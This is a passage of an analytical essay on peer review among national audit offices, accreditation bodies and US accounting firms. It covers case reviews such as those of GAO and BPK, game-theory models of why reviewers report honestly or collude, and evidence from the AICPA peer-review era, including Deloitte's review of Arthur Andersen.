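GAO issued 694 audit products in 2022, so the files covered roughly 4 per cent of a year's output. The reviewers chose the files to represent different teams, risk levels and sources of work. Because they did not choose at random, their results cannot be used to estimate an error rate for all GAO audits.

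GAO received a pass and three suggestions. One was to tell Congress more about when it would start work it had accepted. Another was to explain more clearly the criteria it uses to judge agencies in its reports.

The remaining suggestion concerned the audit of the US government's consolidated accounts. GAO's chief accountant had both signed the audit report and carried out the quality review, which is supposed to be an objective check on the audit team's main judgements. Usually at GAO, the executive who directs the audit signs the report. The reviewers found that the staff understood their roles and did not call the arrangement a breach of the standards, but they suggested recording the roles and the reasons for them more clearly. A reader who saw only the rating would not learn about this arrangement, which touches on the separation between doing an audit and checking it.

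The team also closed seven suggestions left over from earlier reviews. Most dealt with communication. In response, GAO had increased the number of analysts who specialise in writing and graphics, required audit teams to involve them early, and added four writing courses. Two of the seven dated from the 2013 review and had stayed formally open for about nine years, although GAO had acted on at least one of them by 2017.

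All six reviews of GAO since 2004 were favourable. After the latest one, GAO (2023) announced that it had received the "highest possible rating", which is a pass on a three-level scale. GAO may simply be a very good audit office. But it chose its reviewers, and because none of the reviews was unfavourable, they don't show how bad an office must be before the colleagues it invites give it a lower rating.

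On a smaller scale, the inspectors general of other federal bodies also review GAO's inspector general, who audits GAO itself. According to GAO OIG's *Peer Review Reports*, the National Credit Union Administration's inspector general gave GAO's OIG a rating of pass in 2018.

GAO's peers said little about the questions that now divide its supporters and critics. GAO had an acting head in February 2026. In *Congress Should Conduct Oversight of GAO during Its Leadership Transition* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, urged Congress to examine the office. It also wants to remove GAO's duties under the Impoundment Control Act, which restricts a president's power to withhold money Congress has approved. Its *Congress Should Reform the Government Accountability Office* calls such duties "politically charged". Foreign auditors can judge how well GAO carries out its duties,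 but they have no authority to decide what those duties should be.

### The European Court of Auditors and Indonesia

The national audit offices of Switzerland, Sweden, Canada and Slovenia reviewed the European Court of Auditors, which audits the European Union's budget. According to the Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Peer review of the European Court of Auditors*, the work began in autumn 2023, and the team presented preliminary findings to the Court's members and directors a year later. It delivered a first draft at the end of January 2025. The team confirmed the Court's high standards and made 14 recommendations.

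Indonesia's audit office, known as BPK, has less choice about being reviewed, because constitutional law requires a review every five years, according to the Austrian Court of Audit's *ACA President Margit Kraker met the President of the Republic of Indonesia* (2024). The Austrian office calls the review an audit, although under INTOSAI's definition it is not one.

The legal duty leaves BPK a good deal of control. The German audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, reports that it started work with its Austrian and Swiss colleagues in July 2023 at BPK's request, under a memorandum signed by all four offices. BPK also requested the subjects of the review, according to the Swiss Federal Audit Office (2024). Germany examined human resources, Austria examined ethics and integrity, and Switzerland examined information technology. The team worked remotely at first, then spent two weeks in Jakarta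 in May 2024.

The review found high standards in all three areas and made 25 recommendations. BPK received the report on 6 August and handed it to the leaders of parliament the next day (BPK, 2024). Quick delivery to parliament makes a report harder to suppress. But none of the three areas was the quality of BPK's audits, so the law guaranteed a review but not that it would cover the office's main work.

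A team from Poland, Norway and Estonia wrote the *Peer Review Report on the Audit Board of the Republic of Indonesia* (Prokopczyk, Zyman and colleagues, 2019). None of their offices took part in the next review, in 2024. A complete change of team brings in people with no earlier verdict to defend, but it also means that none of them saw the office five years before. Accreditation bodies may keep a minority of the old team so that some reviewers have seen the institution before.

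### Seven offices and their governments

The reviews of GAO and the European Court of Auditors concerned large, well-funded institutions. INTOSAI's 2016 report on independence covers offices in more difficult positions. Auditors from the Austrian Court of Audit reviewed the audit offices of Albania, Bhutan, Ecuador, Ethiopia, Trinidad and Tobago, Tunisia and Vanuatu between January and April of that year. In six of the seven reviews, a colleague from another country in the region joined them. Austria's development agency paid much of the cost.

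The teams assessed each office against the eight principles of the Mexico Declaration, INTOSAI's 2007 statement on independence. These cover the legal framework, the security of the head of the office, the mandate, access to information, the duty to report, freedom to publish, follow-up, and control over money and staff. The teams used questionnaires and documents, and interviewed people in the office, the legislature and the government. They also spoke to outsiders such as diplomats and World Bank staff, so they did not depend on the office's account alone.

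INTOSAI presents the results under the letters A to G to conceal which office is which. This provides little anonymity, because the report lists the seven countries and gives each office's staff numbers, which range from 12 to 2,121.

On paper, the offices looked well protected. The constitutions of all seven countries contained provisions on their independence, and all seven had a legal right to the information they needed. Practice was often different:

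- Four offices had met active obstruction when they sought information, and only two of them had taken legal action.
- One country had removed the head of its audit office twice, in 2011 and 2014. Three offices had gone a year or more without an appointed head.
- In all seven countries, the government controlled or regulated the office's access to resources. Six offices had to negotiate their budgets with officials whom they also audited.
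- One office was free by law to publish its reports after presenting them to parliament, but a parliamentary committee never put them on its agenda, so the office could not publish them.

These findings are much harsher than those about GAO or BPK, which suggests that invited reviewers can be blunt. But the reviewers mainly criticised governments. An office that wants a larger budget or freer access to files has a stronger case when foreign colleagues confirm that it lacks them, but it might be less eager to hear that its auditors are careless. Candour about independence is therefore only limited evidence that reviewers would be as candid about poor work.

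The overall report makes recommendations to INTOSAI, the United Nations and aid donors. It suggests that INTOSAI draft model laws, for example on appointing and removing the head of an audit office, and that donors promote the eight principles in their projects. Neither INTOSAI nor the reviewers could make a finance ministry give up its control of the budget. Courts had more effect in the few cases that reached them. Two offices had their authority to audit public finances challenged, and litigation confirmed the authority of one. A court decision also led one country to amend its audit office law.

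### How the two kinds of peer evaluation compare

| | Accreditation bodies | National audit offices |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | Joining and staying in the recognition arrangement depends on evaluation, about every four years | Voluntary, with the United States and Indonesia as named exceptions |
| Choice of reviewer | The regional group's committee appoints the team, and the body may object to members | The reviewed office invites its reviewers |
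| Common standard | ISO/IEC 17011 and a shared reporting template | The partners agree on scope and criteria for each review |
| Publicity | The report is confidential, but the list of recognised bodies is public | The reviewed office decides, though GAO must publish its report |
| Sanction | Other members can suspend or expel the body | The reviewers have none |

Accreditation bodies have a stricter system of peer review than audit offices on every point except publicity. This may be because an accreditation body could lose its recognition and so has a strong reason to want its faults kept confidential, whereas an audit office risks less by publishing advice it is free to ignore.

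This openness is less useful because the reviews follow no common standard. GAO's reviewers examined quality control in its audits, while BPK's examined staffing, ethics and computer systems. Someone who read both reports could not tell which audit office was better, even though both reviews were obligatory.

Letting offices choose their reviewers also seems to concentrate the work in a few of them. Sweden and Canada reviewed both GAO and the European Court of Auditors. Switzerland reviewed the Court and BPK, and Norway took part in reviews of BPK and GAO. Austria took part in all seven independence reviews and in the 2024 review of BPK. These cases are too few to describe the whole of INTOSAI, but in them offices seem to invite reviewers from a small, experienced group rather than review one another in a circle. INTOSAI advises offices to consider previous experience when choosing partners,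 which would encourage this pattern. Experienced reviewers probably do better work, but any blind spot they share would affect many reviews.

### Advice or oversight

A review that an office orders for itself looks more like advice than oversight. The office can choose a safe subject and sympathetic reviewers, and then ignore the result. If it expects serious criticism, it can avoid a review altogether. INTOSAI does not really dispute this, since it refers to advice in its own definition of peer review.

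INTOSAI bases the rule that reviews are voluntary on the Mexico Declaration on the independence of audit offices. If reviews were compulsory, someone would have to order them, and in many countries that would be the government or a parliament it controls. A hostile minister could order a review during an awkward audit to tie up the office's staff, or pick reviewers from a friendly state. The seven independence reviews show that this danger is realistic. In one of the countries, a commission of the executive could remove the head of the audit office for incompetence, and it might use a critical peer review as an excuse.

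This is a good reason to keep governments from choosing the reviewers, subjects and dates, but it does not follow that the reviewed office must control all three. Indonesia's law sets the interval between reviews but lets BPK choose what the reviewers examine. INTOSAI's members could agree to regular reviews in which INTOSAI appoints the reviewers and every team must examine a sample of audit files. Such a rule would not give any government more power over an audit office. But offices have little reason to accept it, because they have no recognition to lose if they refuse.

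A rule that every office must publish its peer review report is harder to defend. When an office's head has secure tenure, a critical report causes some embarrassment and gives parliament useful information. But the same report could help to end the office's independence if the executive can dismiss its head. An office in that position could still publish the reviewers' names and the scope and date of the review, so that outsiders would know the report exists and could ask why it is being withheld.

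## Why a reviewer who will be reviewed might report honestly

The rules of peer evaluation require an evaluator to report every defect she finds, but they don't give her a reason to want to when the body she criticises may one day evaluate her own employer. Economists have studied this problem for decades, usually with police forces, restaurants or lobbying groups in mind. Most of their answers depend on what the evaluator loses by being honest and who pays for her silence.

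### Legal and illegal strategies

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz sets this against Juvenal's suspicion that the guards are no better than the people they watch, and asks when enforcement can work. In his framework, a mechanism consists of the moves open to each participant and a rule that assigns an outcome to every combination of moves. A mechanism becomes a game once we specify how much each participant likes each outcome. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of moves in which no player can gain by changing only their own move.

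Some economists conclude that such an equilibrium enforces itself. Hurwicz denies this because their argument covers only the moves that the rules allow, which he calls legal strategies. The "true game" also includes illegal ones. An evaluator's legal strategy is to examine the files and report what she finds, but she can also leave out a defect or approve files she never opened. Honest reporting may be her best legal strategy and still be worse for her than one of these. The economists also assume that somebody will carry out the prescribed outcome, but a circle of peers expels a member only if enough of the others vote for it.

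Hurwicz says enforcement succeeds when illegal strategies are less attractive than legal ones. He thinks it is too strict to require that every illegal strategy be worse than some legal one no matter what the other players do, because even a normally law-abiding person may gain nothing by obeying the law if everyone else breaks it. An evaluator's honesty can therefore depend on how honest she expects her colleagues to be.

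Hurwicz points out that people often obey rules despite the oversight regress, and he offers several reasons. Some enforcement is mechanical, like the spikes in a car park that slash the tyres of drivers who leave by the wrong exit. Some people, whom he calls "intervenors", have the scruples to stay honest and the power to restrain others. Voters can also remove the supervisors of corrupt officials, although those same officials are supposed to protect the voters.

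Ambition can also give a reviewer a reason to report honestly. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Higher judicial officials broke up the arrangement with a sting operation, which advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

He gives the ring of three guards only one short paragraph. He calls it a special case and adds that any of the guards could be an intervenor, but he does not explain why a self-interested guard would watch honestly.

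### A small model of retaliation

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. A reviewer has found a serious defect. If she keeps quiet, the defect leads to a scandal with probability q. The scandal causes a loss of trust S, which the circle's n members share equally, so her employer's expected loss from her silence is qS/n.

An honest report averts the scandal but offends the reviewed body. If that body staffs the next review of her employer, it takes revenge worth R. Each of the other n − 1 members is equally likely to get that job. Because the next review is years away, a factor d reduces the loss to its present value. Honesty therefore costs dR/(n − 1), and it pays when

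q > d × (R/S) × n/(n − 1).

Suppose that d is 0.81, roughly what a discount of 5 per cent a year gives over four years, and that revenge does a tenth as much harm as the scandal. In a pair, honesty is the better choice only if q is above 0.162, or about one in six. In a circle of forty, the threshold is 0.083, or about one in twelve. The threshold never falls below 0.081, however large the circle becomes.

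Enlarging the circle helps so little because its two effects nearly cancel out. Going from two members to forty cuts the chance of revenge from certainty to 1 in 39, but it also cuts the reviewer's share of the scandal from a half to a fortieth. About half of the improvement comes from adding a third member.

Revenge is a realistic assumption. Naked Capitalism's *How can small groups put a stop to bad behaviour?* (2011), a guest post on experiments with small groups, reports that repeated opportunities to punish led to revenge and feuds. The subjects were not professional evaluators, who have reputations to protect and less freedom to punish whom they like, so we cannot use the experiments to estimate R.

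### Who pays for silence, and who pays for honesty

The result is very different if the silent reviewer's employer suffers all the damage from the scandal. The threshold is then d(R/S)/(n − 1), which gives 0.081 for a pair and about 0.002 for forty members. It falls because a larger circle now reduces the revenge a reviewer faces but not the blame.

One accreditation body could hardly pay for damage to forty, but bearing part of the loss would be enough to encourage honest reporting. If it bore a quarter, the threshold for forty members would still be only 0.008. To assign blame, the circle would need records of who examined which files, and it would have to trace defects to reviews done years earlier. It should also excuse reviewers for defects they could not reasonably have found. Otherwise they would protect themselves by filling their reports with trivial findings.

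Retaliation against the evaluator's career has the opposite effect. Under the promotion rules for accreditation evaluators, a reviewed body can hurt her through its feedback even if it never staffs a review of her employer. The loss comes soon and does not depend on who is assigned to review whom. If it is also worth a tenth of S, the threshold becomes n(R/S), which is 0.2 for a pair but reaches 1 at ten members, a level no probability can exceed.

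These figures exaggerate the danger, because the loss of one person's career is far less than a tenth of the loss from a scandal that damages a whole profession. If the career loss were 0.5 per cent of S, the threshold for forty members would be 0.2. But the evaluator bears little of her employer's loss, and she may have another job by the time the scandal breaks.

### When leniency is the norm

So far I have assumed that only the offended body wants revenge. But if members have come to expect gentle reports from one another, an honest reviewer breaks a custom they all rely on, and whoever reviews her employer next may punish her employer for it. The chance of revenge then no longer falls as the circle grows, and the threshold becomes n × d × (R/S). In a circle of thirteen or more, honesty can then never be in the reviewer's interest.

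| Case | Honesty pays when q exceeds | Pair | Forty members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members share the scandal; only the offended body retaliates | d(R/S) × n/(n − 1) | 0.162 | 0.083 |
| The silent reviewer's employer bears the whole loss | d(R/S)/(n − 1) | 0.081 | 0.002 |
| Retaliation hits the evaluator's career at once | n(R/S) | 0.2 | 4 (impossible) |
| Every member punishes an honest report | n × d(R/S) | 0.162 | 3.24 (impossible) |

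A lone honest report also achieves less when the other reviewers are lenient, because the defects they overlook can still cause a scandal. If the report removes only a tenth of the risk, the threshold for forty members rises from 0.083 to 0.83, even when only the offended body retaliates.

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied how groups come to enforce a rule without a central authority. His simulated players differ in boldness, their readiness to break the rule, and in vengefulness, their readiness to punish others who break it. Successful strategies gain more imitators in the next generation. Punishing lowers the punisher's own score, so a player does best by leaving it to others, and if enough players do so, nobody enforces the rule. Axelrod's remedy was a "metanorm", under which players also punish anyone who saw a violation and did not punish it.

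In peer evaluation, a metanorm would expose an evaluator's own employer to a penalty if she overlooked a defect. With forty members, the revenge she risks by reporting averages only about 2 per cent of R, so an expected penalty slightly above that would make honesty the better choice even if no scandal ever followed. Two regulators that evaluate only each other cannot have such a metanorm, since the only body that could punish the silence is the one that benefits from it.

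Researchers who repeated Axelrod's simulations disagree about how reliable his results are. Matthews (2015), in *Evolution of Norms*, found that metanorms led the players to stable, high vengefulness more quickly and predictably. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances can be deceiving*, got the opposite of Axelrod's results when they ran the model for longer or slightly changed its parameters. *The evolution of metanorms* generally supports Axelrod, but reports that metanorms fail between groups of unequal power unless the players have a more elaborate system of sanctions. This exception matters for accreditation because a large body that supplies many of a region's evaluators is harder to punish than a new member that needs everyone's vote.

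Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems*, object that Axelrod's model assumes players know about every violation and every punishment. But regulators who review one another rarely know when a reviewer has kept quiet about a fault. Their best chance to find out is the next review, when a mostly new team reads the earlier report and may discover an old fault that it left out.

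Once every reviewer is lenient, the leniency may not disappear by itself. According to *Axelrod's metanorms models*, a group in which everyone follows the same strategy would stay that way forever if players never changed strategy at random. Such changes do happen in a real group of regulators, for example when a new member arrives with stricter habits, but that member also needs the others' votes.

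### Auditing the auditors in a ring

In *Peer discipline and incentives within groups*, Levine and Modica (2016) answer Juvenal's question of who guards the guards by arguing that they must guard each other, in a game with no definite end. If everyone knew which audit was the last, its auditor could skip it without risk. The previous auditor would then have nobody to fear, and so on back to the first.

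In their model, each member of a group first decides whether to do what the group has agreed. The members then audit one another in a ring. In the first round, each auditor checks his neighbour's original decision. In later rounds, he checks whether the neighbour carried out the previous audit. A bad signal leads to punishment, and since signals are sometimes wrong, some innocent members are punished too. After every round there is a chance the process stops.

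An auditor will do an audit if skipping it would raise his expected punishment by at least the cost of the audit. Suppose an audit costs a tenth of the punishment, and skipping it raises the probability of a bad signal from 5 to 45 per cent. Auditing is then worthwhile if the probability of another round is at least a quarter. At exactly that probability, auditing would last about 1.3 rounds on average once it had begun. An oversight regress can therefore be short and inexpensive in practice, provided nobody knows in advance where it will stop.

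The ring can also work in large groups. Levine and Modica apply it to a public good, where a member pays 1 to contribute and the group divides a benefit of s equally. Without audits, members contribute only if the group has no more than s members, because each member's share shrinks as the group grows. The reviewer's share of the scandal shrinks in the same way. With audits, everyone contributes whatever the group's size if the benefit and punishment are large enough, because each member faces his own penalty. This assumes that auditors can see their neighbours' behaviour as clearly in a large group as in a small one.

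The members may be tempted to call off the audits, because once they have made their original decisions, further audits only bring them work and punishment. If they can meet easily, they will agree to stop, and if everyone foresees this, the threat of an audit has no effect from the start. Levine and Modica conclude that a new agreement must be hard to reach, and they imagine a group that smashes its phones after the first meeting so that it can't renegotiate. Accreditation bodies meet regularly and can change their rules by vote, so the main thing they would lose by relaxing the evaluations is the trust of outsiders.

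The model does not require the agreed behaviour to be good. Levine and Modica mention criminal gangs among the groups that discipline their members. A circle that agreed on leniency could use the same ring of audits to punish honest reviewers.

### Private deals between guards

In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) observes that Hurwicz's ring is also open to collusion because each guard has some indirect control over the guard who watches him. Suppose A reviews B, B reviews C, and C reviews A. If A writes a harsh report on B, B cannot review A in return, but it can offer C a gentle review in exchange for a harsh one of A.

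Strulovici then removes the ring and gives every monitor a new monitor, and finds that honest monitoring still fails. A monitor who discovers wrongdoing can take a bribe to stay silent. To prevent this, his reward for exposing it must be at least as large as the culprit's punishment. Otherwise, both could gain by hiding the evidence and sharing what they save. But a large reward tempts him to make accusations without investigating. Only the next monitor can deter him, by exposing the false accusation so that he is punished. That monitor then needs an even larger reward to refuse a bribe.

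Because investigations sometimes fail to find the truth, rewards must grow by at least a fixed percentage from each monitor to the next. If monitors don't collude and rewards have any upper limit, no monitor in the chain investigates truthfully.

This result depends on the strong assumptions that the monitors have no ethical motives and that any two neighbours in the chain can make a deal that benefits them both. Strulovici takes the result as a sign of how much institutions depend on ethical behaviour, which recalls Hurwicz's intervenors. He also notes that using several monitors at each level might make collusion harder, and accreditation bodies do this when they send large teams from many countries. But their evaluators can collude without taking bribes, by trading leniency.

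### Planting a defect

*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010) describes a way to test a monitor whose observations nobody else can check. Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to compare the till with the night's bills. If she pays him extra for reporting a mismatch, he will report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to count. So she sometimes takes money from the till in secret. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none, so he has to count the money to know what to report.

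Rahman works out the payments for a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. Suppose their employer secretly tells Friday to be idle one time in ten. Robinson earns 10 for correctly reporting idleness, 1.11 for correctly reporting work and nothing for a mistake. He earns an average of 2 if he checks and 1 if he always gives the same answer. If checking takes effort equivalent to a loss of 1, he is equally well off either way, and slightly higher payments make checking the better choice.

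Rahman also has an answer to the regress. The employer can use planted cases to discourage lapses that change how likely a monitor is to make each report. Nobody needs to watch for lapses that leave those likelihoods unchanged, because the monitor still detects bad work as well as an honest one would.

Such tests are common. Airport security managers project images of bombs onto inspectors' screens, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, mixes in pictures of known quality. GAO set up a unit in 2005 that smuggled nuclear materials across the border to test the patrols.

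A group of peers could plant a defect in the files an evaluation team will read, such as a calibration certificate that expired before the laboratory used the instrument. An evaluator who cannot tell planted defects from real ones risks being caught whenever she leaves one out of her report.

The retaliation model gives a rough estimate of the penalty needed to make a reviewer report honestly. If one in twenty of the defects she notices is planted, and she has no scandal to fear, a penalty of about 0.4R for failing to report a planted defect is enough in a circle of forty. In a pair, the penalty would have to be about 15R, because revenge is certain.

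Rahman's method needs someone who knows the right answer and keeps it secret, and he shows that neither Robinson nor Friday could be that person. A circle has no authority above it, so its management committee or secretariat would have to plant the defects. Rahman concedes that the method fails if Friday tells Robinson what the employer asked him to do. Strulovici adds that the employer and the worker could collude.

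In the same way, staff of an accreditation body who knew about a planted defect could warn the evaluators. The committee could avoid this by arranging with a laboratory to give the body's assessors flawed records, as long as no real test result depended on them. If the assessors missed the flaw, it would still be in the file when the evaluators arrived, and nobody at the accreditation body would know it had been planted. But the committee can plant only the kinds of defect it knows about, so this method cannot reveal a blind spot that the committee shares with the evaluators.

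### Can a circle weaken its own penalties?

Lancashire (2026) argues in the preprint *Beyond Hurwicz* that circular mechanisms are unstable. He calls a mechanism circular when the results of one round constrain later rounds, as in reputation systems and some markets, not when guards watch one another in a ring. The instability arises because the penalties respond to what the players do, so players who learn how the mechanism sets the penalties can weaken them and then break the rules with less punishment.

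Mutual evaluation is also circular because the accreditation bodies that face evaluation approve the rules and vote on sanctions. A body that passes a lenient review therefore helps decide how strict later reviews will be.

The usual remedy is to impose a loss that the players cannot influence, such as a court's penalty. Lancashire claims that a narrow class of mechanisms can work without an outside authority. In these mechanisms, participants can see what others do but not why, and anyone who pushes for weaker enforcement must first accept a loss without knowing what will result. His example is Saito, a blockchain protocol.

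The preprint is better as a warning than as a proof. Lancashire deliberately offers no equilibrium analysis, because he believes that representing trust as a variable would destroy what he wants to describe. He also doesn't try to prove that Saito is correct or secure, so readers cannot work out when a particular circle would collapse or survive. He presents Hurwicz as having found decentralised enforcement impossible. That fits the 1972 work he quotes, but Hurwicz called a closely related question open in his 2007 lecture.

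Levine and Modica prove that a ring of auditors can be stable, provided that the members cannot easily agree to call off the audits. This condition fits Lancashire's warning about players who weaken their own penalties. To stay strict, a ring should put some of its enforcement, such as the choice of reviewers, beyond its members' control.

### Rotation and random assignment

In the retaliation model, the offended body had only a 1 in n − 1 chance of staffing the next review, which is true if the circle assigns reviewers at random. If bodies review each other in turn, revenge is certain, and with forty members the threshold rises from 0.083 to 3.24. A large circle that allows return visits is therefore worse than a pair, because the reviewer faces the same revenge for a much smaller share of the scandal.

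A ban on return visits prevents direct revenge. INTOSAI's advice to audit offices amounts to such a ban, while APAC's rule is looser. Rotation preserves the discipline that Levine and Modica describe, since their auditors need only expect that somebody will check them later. The reviews should continue indefinitely, but no two members should be able to count on being paired again.

In a region with only three signatories, a ban on reciprocal reviews leaves one possible reviewer unless others come from outside. Everyone knows who that reviewer will be, so a body offended by an earlier review can approach it in advance.

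Random assignment also has practical limits. A team must understand the field and usually the language, so only qualified people can enter the draw, and a specialised field may have very few of them. A late draw would leave less time for private deals, but evaluators need months to read the documents and arrange travel. The circle could draw the team leader early and decide shortly before the visit which member examines which files. A public lottery would be safer than a choice by the management committee, because members can lobby a committee.

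Keeping individual findings anonymous would protect evaluators further. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, study a corrupt agent who threatens to retaliate against an informed monitor. If the authority intervenes only after the monitor reports, the agent can infer from an intervention that the monitor reported him. An evaluation team can make it harder to tell who made a finding by signing its findings jointly. The management committee could also order follow-up checks of randomly chosen bodies, so that a second visit would not prove that an evaluator had complained.

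These measures would do little among regulators that are already lenient with each other, because every reviewer in the draw would come from a regulator that expects lenient reports.

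## Evidence on leniency between accounting firms and between states

American accounting firms reviewed one another for about 25 years, and most chose their own reviewers. The verdicts were public, so economists could compare them with what clients, regulators and insurers later did. The results partly support the fear behind the retaliation model, that reviewers will be lenient with one another, but they also show that a lenient system can produce useful information.

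### How the firms reviewed one another

Investors rely on accounting firms to audit companies that sell shares to the public. After a series of frauds in the early 1970s, a congressional subcommittee called for government inspection of the auditors. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's association, responded in 1977 with a voluntary programme of peer review. *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016), a survey of 47 studies, reports that too few firms joined. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, threatened to start its own inspections unless the profession accepted compulsory reviews. AICPA's members voted against compulsory reviews once, then accepted them in January 1988.

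According to the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002), about 1,200 firms belonged to the AICPA's section for auditors of listed companies. They audited some 17,000 companies and had a review every three years. The firms' dues funded the Board, a small private body that monitored the review programme on the public's behalf.

A firm could ask AICPA to appoint a review team, use an association of accounting firms to which it belonged, or pick another firm to do the whole review. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, collected 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003 and found that the reviewed firm had picked another firm in 914 of them. AICPA did not allow two firms to review each other, and the sample contains no such pair.

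The reviewers interviewed staff and read a sample of audit files. Like the foreign colleagues who review a national audit office, they mainly judged whether the firm had a sound quality control system and followed it. They issued one opinion for the entire firm. The AICPA did not let them test any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit, so they could not examine some of the audits most likely to have gone wrong.

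Löhlein describes a survey by Russell and Armitage in which almost half of the firms admitted working on the files selected for review before handing them over. A fifth had been able to choose which audits the reviewers would see, and most of those firms chose ones unlikely to attract criticism.

Hilary and Lennox sorted the opinions by severity and counted the clients each firm won and lost in the following year:

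| Opinion | What the reviewers found | Number of reviews | Average net change in clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | No significant weakness | 453 | +3.5% |
| Unmodified, with weaknesses | Significant but not serious weaknesses | 507 | −0.3% |
| Modified or adverse | Serious or very serious weaknesses | 41 | −6.8% |

Only about 4 per cent of firms received a bad opinion, and only seven of those opinions were adverse. One adverse report found that five of the six audits examined were substandard. Hilary and Lennox do not report how many of the 41 firms were large, but larger firms tended to receive better opinions.

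More than half of the firms had at least one significant weakness in a public report, so reviewers were willing to publish criticism. Either they were much less willing to fail a firm or few firms deserved to fail, so the low failure rate does not prove that they were lenient.

### Deloitte's review of Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, the fifth-largest accounting firm, audited the energy company Enron, which filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its earnings. Deloitte & Touche was reviewing Andersen at the time. Andersen's chief executive, Joe Berardino, quoted in Accountancy Age's *Andersen braced for Enron probe* (2001), favoured extending the review to other offices, including the Houston office that had audited Enron.

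Deloitte examined 240 audits and found reasonable assurance that Andersen's quality control met professional standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review*. Deloitte also did the previous review, in 1998, and reported no problems. This time the Public Oversight Board sent three or four of its own staff to monitor the work.

According to Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002), the report criticised poor documentation on some audits, weaknesses in Andersen's communication with clients' audit committees, and shortcomings in the letters in which a client's managers vouch for what they have told the auditor. The overall opinion was still unmodified. Soon afterwards Andersen admitted that its staff had shredded documents about Enron.

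Deloitte's motives are hard to infer from the result, although critics took the case as proof that the firms were protecting one another. A former SEC chairman told the Senate in February 2002 that peer review was "too incestuous". Deloitte competed with Andersen for large clients, so it had something to gain from a harsh report. But it also had reasons to hold back, because few firms were large enough to review Deloitte in turn, and a scandal about peer review would have hurt all of them.

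Deloitte may also have reviewed Andersen honestly and still missed the problem. A firm can have good manuals, trained staff and tidy files in most of 240 audits, yet fail badly on one client that pays it a great deal. Enron had paid Andersen about $1 million a week for auditing and consulting. A review that ends in a single opinion on the whole firm is poorly suited to finding such a failure, whoever carries it out. On 17 January 2002 the Public Oversight Board asked a separate AICPA committee that investigated alleged audit failures to examine Andersen's audits of Enron.

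### The board that monitored the reviews

By then the Board was close to giving up. Its last report describes how the firms had limited what it could do. In May 2000, the AICPA's section for auditors of listed companies refused to pay for special reviews, requested by the SEC, of whether the large firms obeyed the rules on independence from their clients. The large firms then agreed to more limited reviews, but 21 months later the Board had still not been able to carry them out.

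In January 2002 the SEC's chairman announced a plan for a new regulator without consulting the Board. Three days later the Board's members voted unanimously to disband. They compared their decision to an auditor resigning from a client whose accounts it can no longer audit properly.

The Board proposed an independent institute whose own employees would review every firm with more than 100 listed clients. Other firms would still review smaller firms, but the institute would choose the reviewers, pay them and receive their reports. This would have kept the peers' expertise while removing a firm's control over who reviewed it.

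In the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose inspectors may not be current employees of accounting firms. The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and the others every three years. Listed companies fund it through fees. Peer review continued, but from 2004 it covered only audits of unlisted clients.

### Did a bad review cost a firm clients?

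Hilary and Lennox found that a bad opinion made a difference to clients, which suggests that clients did not consider the reviews worthless. Of the 41 firms with a modified or adverse opinion, 12 lost more clients than they gained over the next year and only two gained more than they lost. Among the firms with clean opinions, 60 had a net gain and 29 a net loss. The pattern remained when they allowed for the firm's size, pending lawsuits and changes in its clients the year before.

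Two further tests suggest that clients were responding to the opinion, not leaving firms they already knew were bad. In the 12 months before an opinion, a firm's gains and losses of clients were not significantly linked to the coming verdict. Clients' decisions were also related to weaknesses they could not have seen, such as a gap in internal controls, but not to weaknesses they could have noticed.

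The effect was modest. Three-quarters of the firms had no net change in clients, and the estimate for bad opinions depends on 41 firms. Löhlein reports surveys in which almost two-thirds of companies' audit committees did not consider peer reviews when recommending an auditor, and bank lending officers gave them little weight. The surveys are compatible with Hilary and Lennox's findings if a minority of clients read the reports and acted on them.

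### Did the verdicts match the quality of the audits?

Clients' behaviour is only indirect evidence, because clients can react to a verdict that is wrong. *Is Self-Regulated Peer Review Effective at Signaling Audit Quality?* (Casterella, Jensen and Knechel, 2009) tested the reviews more directly, using private data from a company that insures accounting firms against liability. Firms with unfavourable reviews were more likely to overwork their staff and take on risky clients. The number of weaknesses in a review was also associated with audit failure, measured by lawsuits and malpractice claims. This is some of the best evidence in favour of the reviews, because an insurer has no interest in flattering the profession.

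Hilary and Lennox found a similar result in SEC enforcement. Thirty-three firms in their sample had clients that the SEC cited for materially misleading accounts, and the misstatements predated the review. Such cases were rarer among firms with clean opinions and more common among those with many weaknesses. However, SEC staff could read the reviews and may have used them to decide where to investigate.

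Gunny and Zhang's *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, which judged auditors by the accounts of the companies they audited, reached a less favourable conclusion. According to Lennox and Pittman's summary in *Auditing the auditors* (2010), clients' earnings were of lower quality where PCAOB inspectors had found breaches of accounting rules, but earnings quality had no significant relationship with the peer reviews.

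The disagreement may come from the choice of measure. A review of a firm's quality control could reveal overworked staff and careless acceptance of clients, which lead to claims against the firm, but reveal little about the accounts of a particular listed company. Deloitte's review of Andersen would fit this explanation.

The PCAOB seems to have found the peer reviews useful. Lennox and Pittman show that it inspected the firms with the worst reviews first. Of the previously peer-reviewed firms it inspected in 2004, 12.2 per cent had received a modified or adverse opinion. The share fell to 2.9 per cent in 2005 and to zero in the next two years. Its inspectors also reported more weaknesses at firms with bad peer reviews. These findings are not a fully independent check on the reviews, since inspectors who expect trouble may look harder for it.

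### Choosing a friendly reviewer

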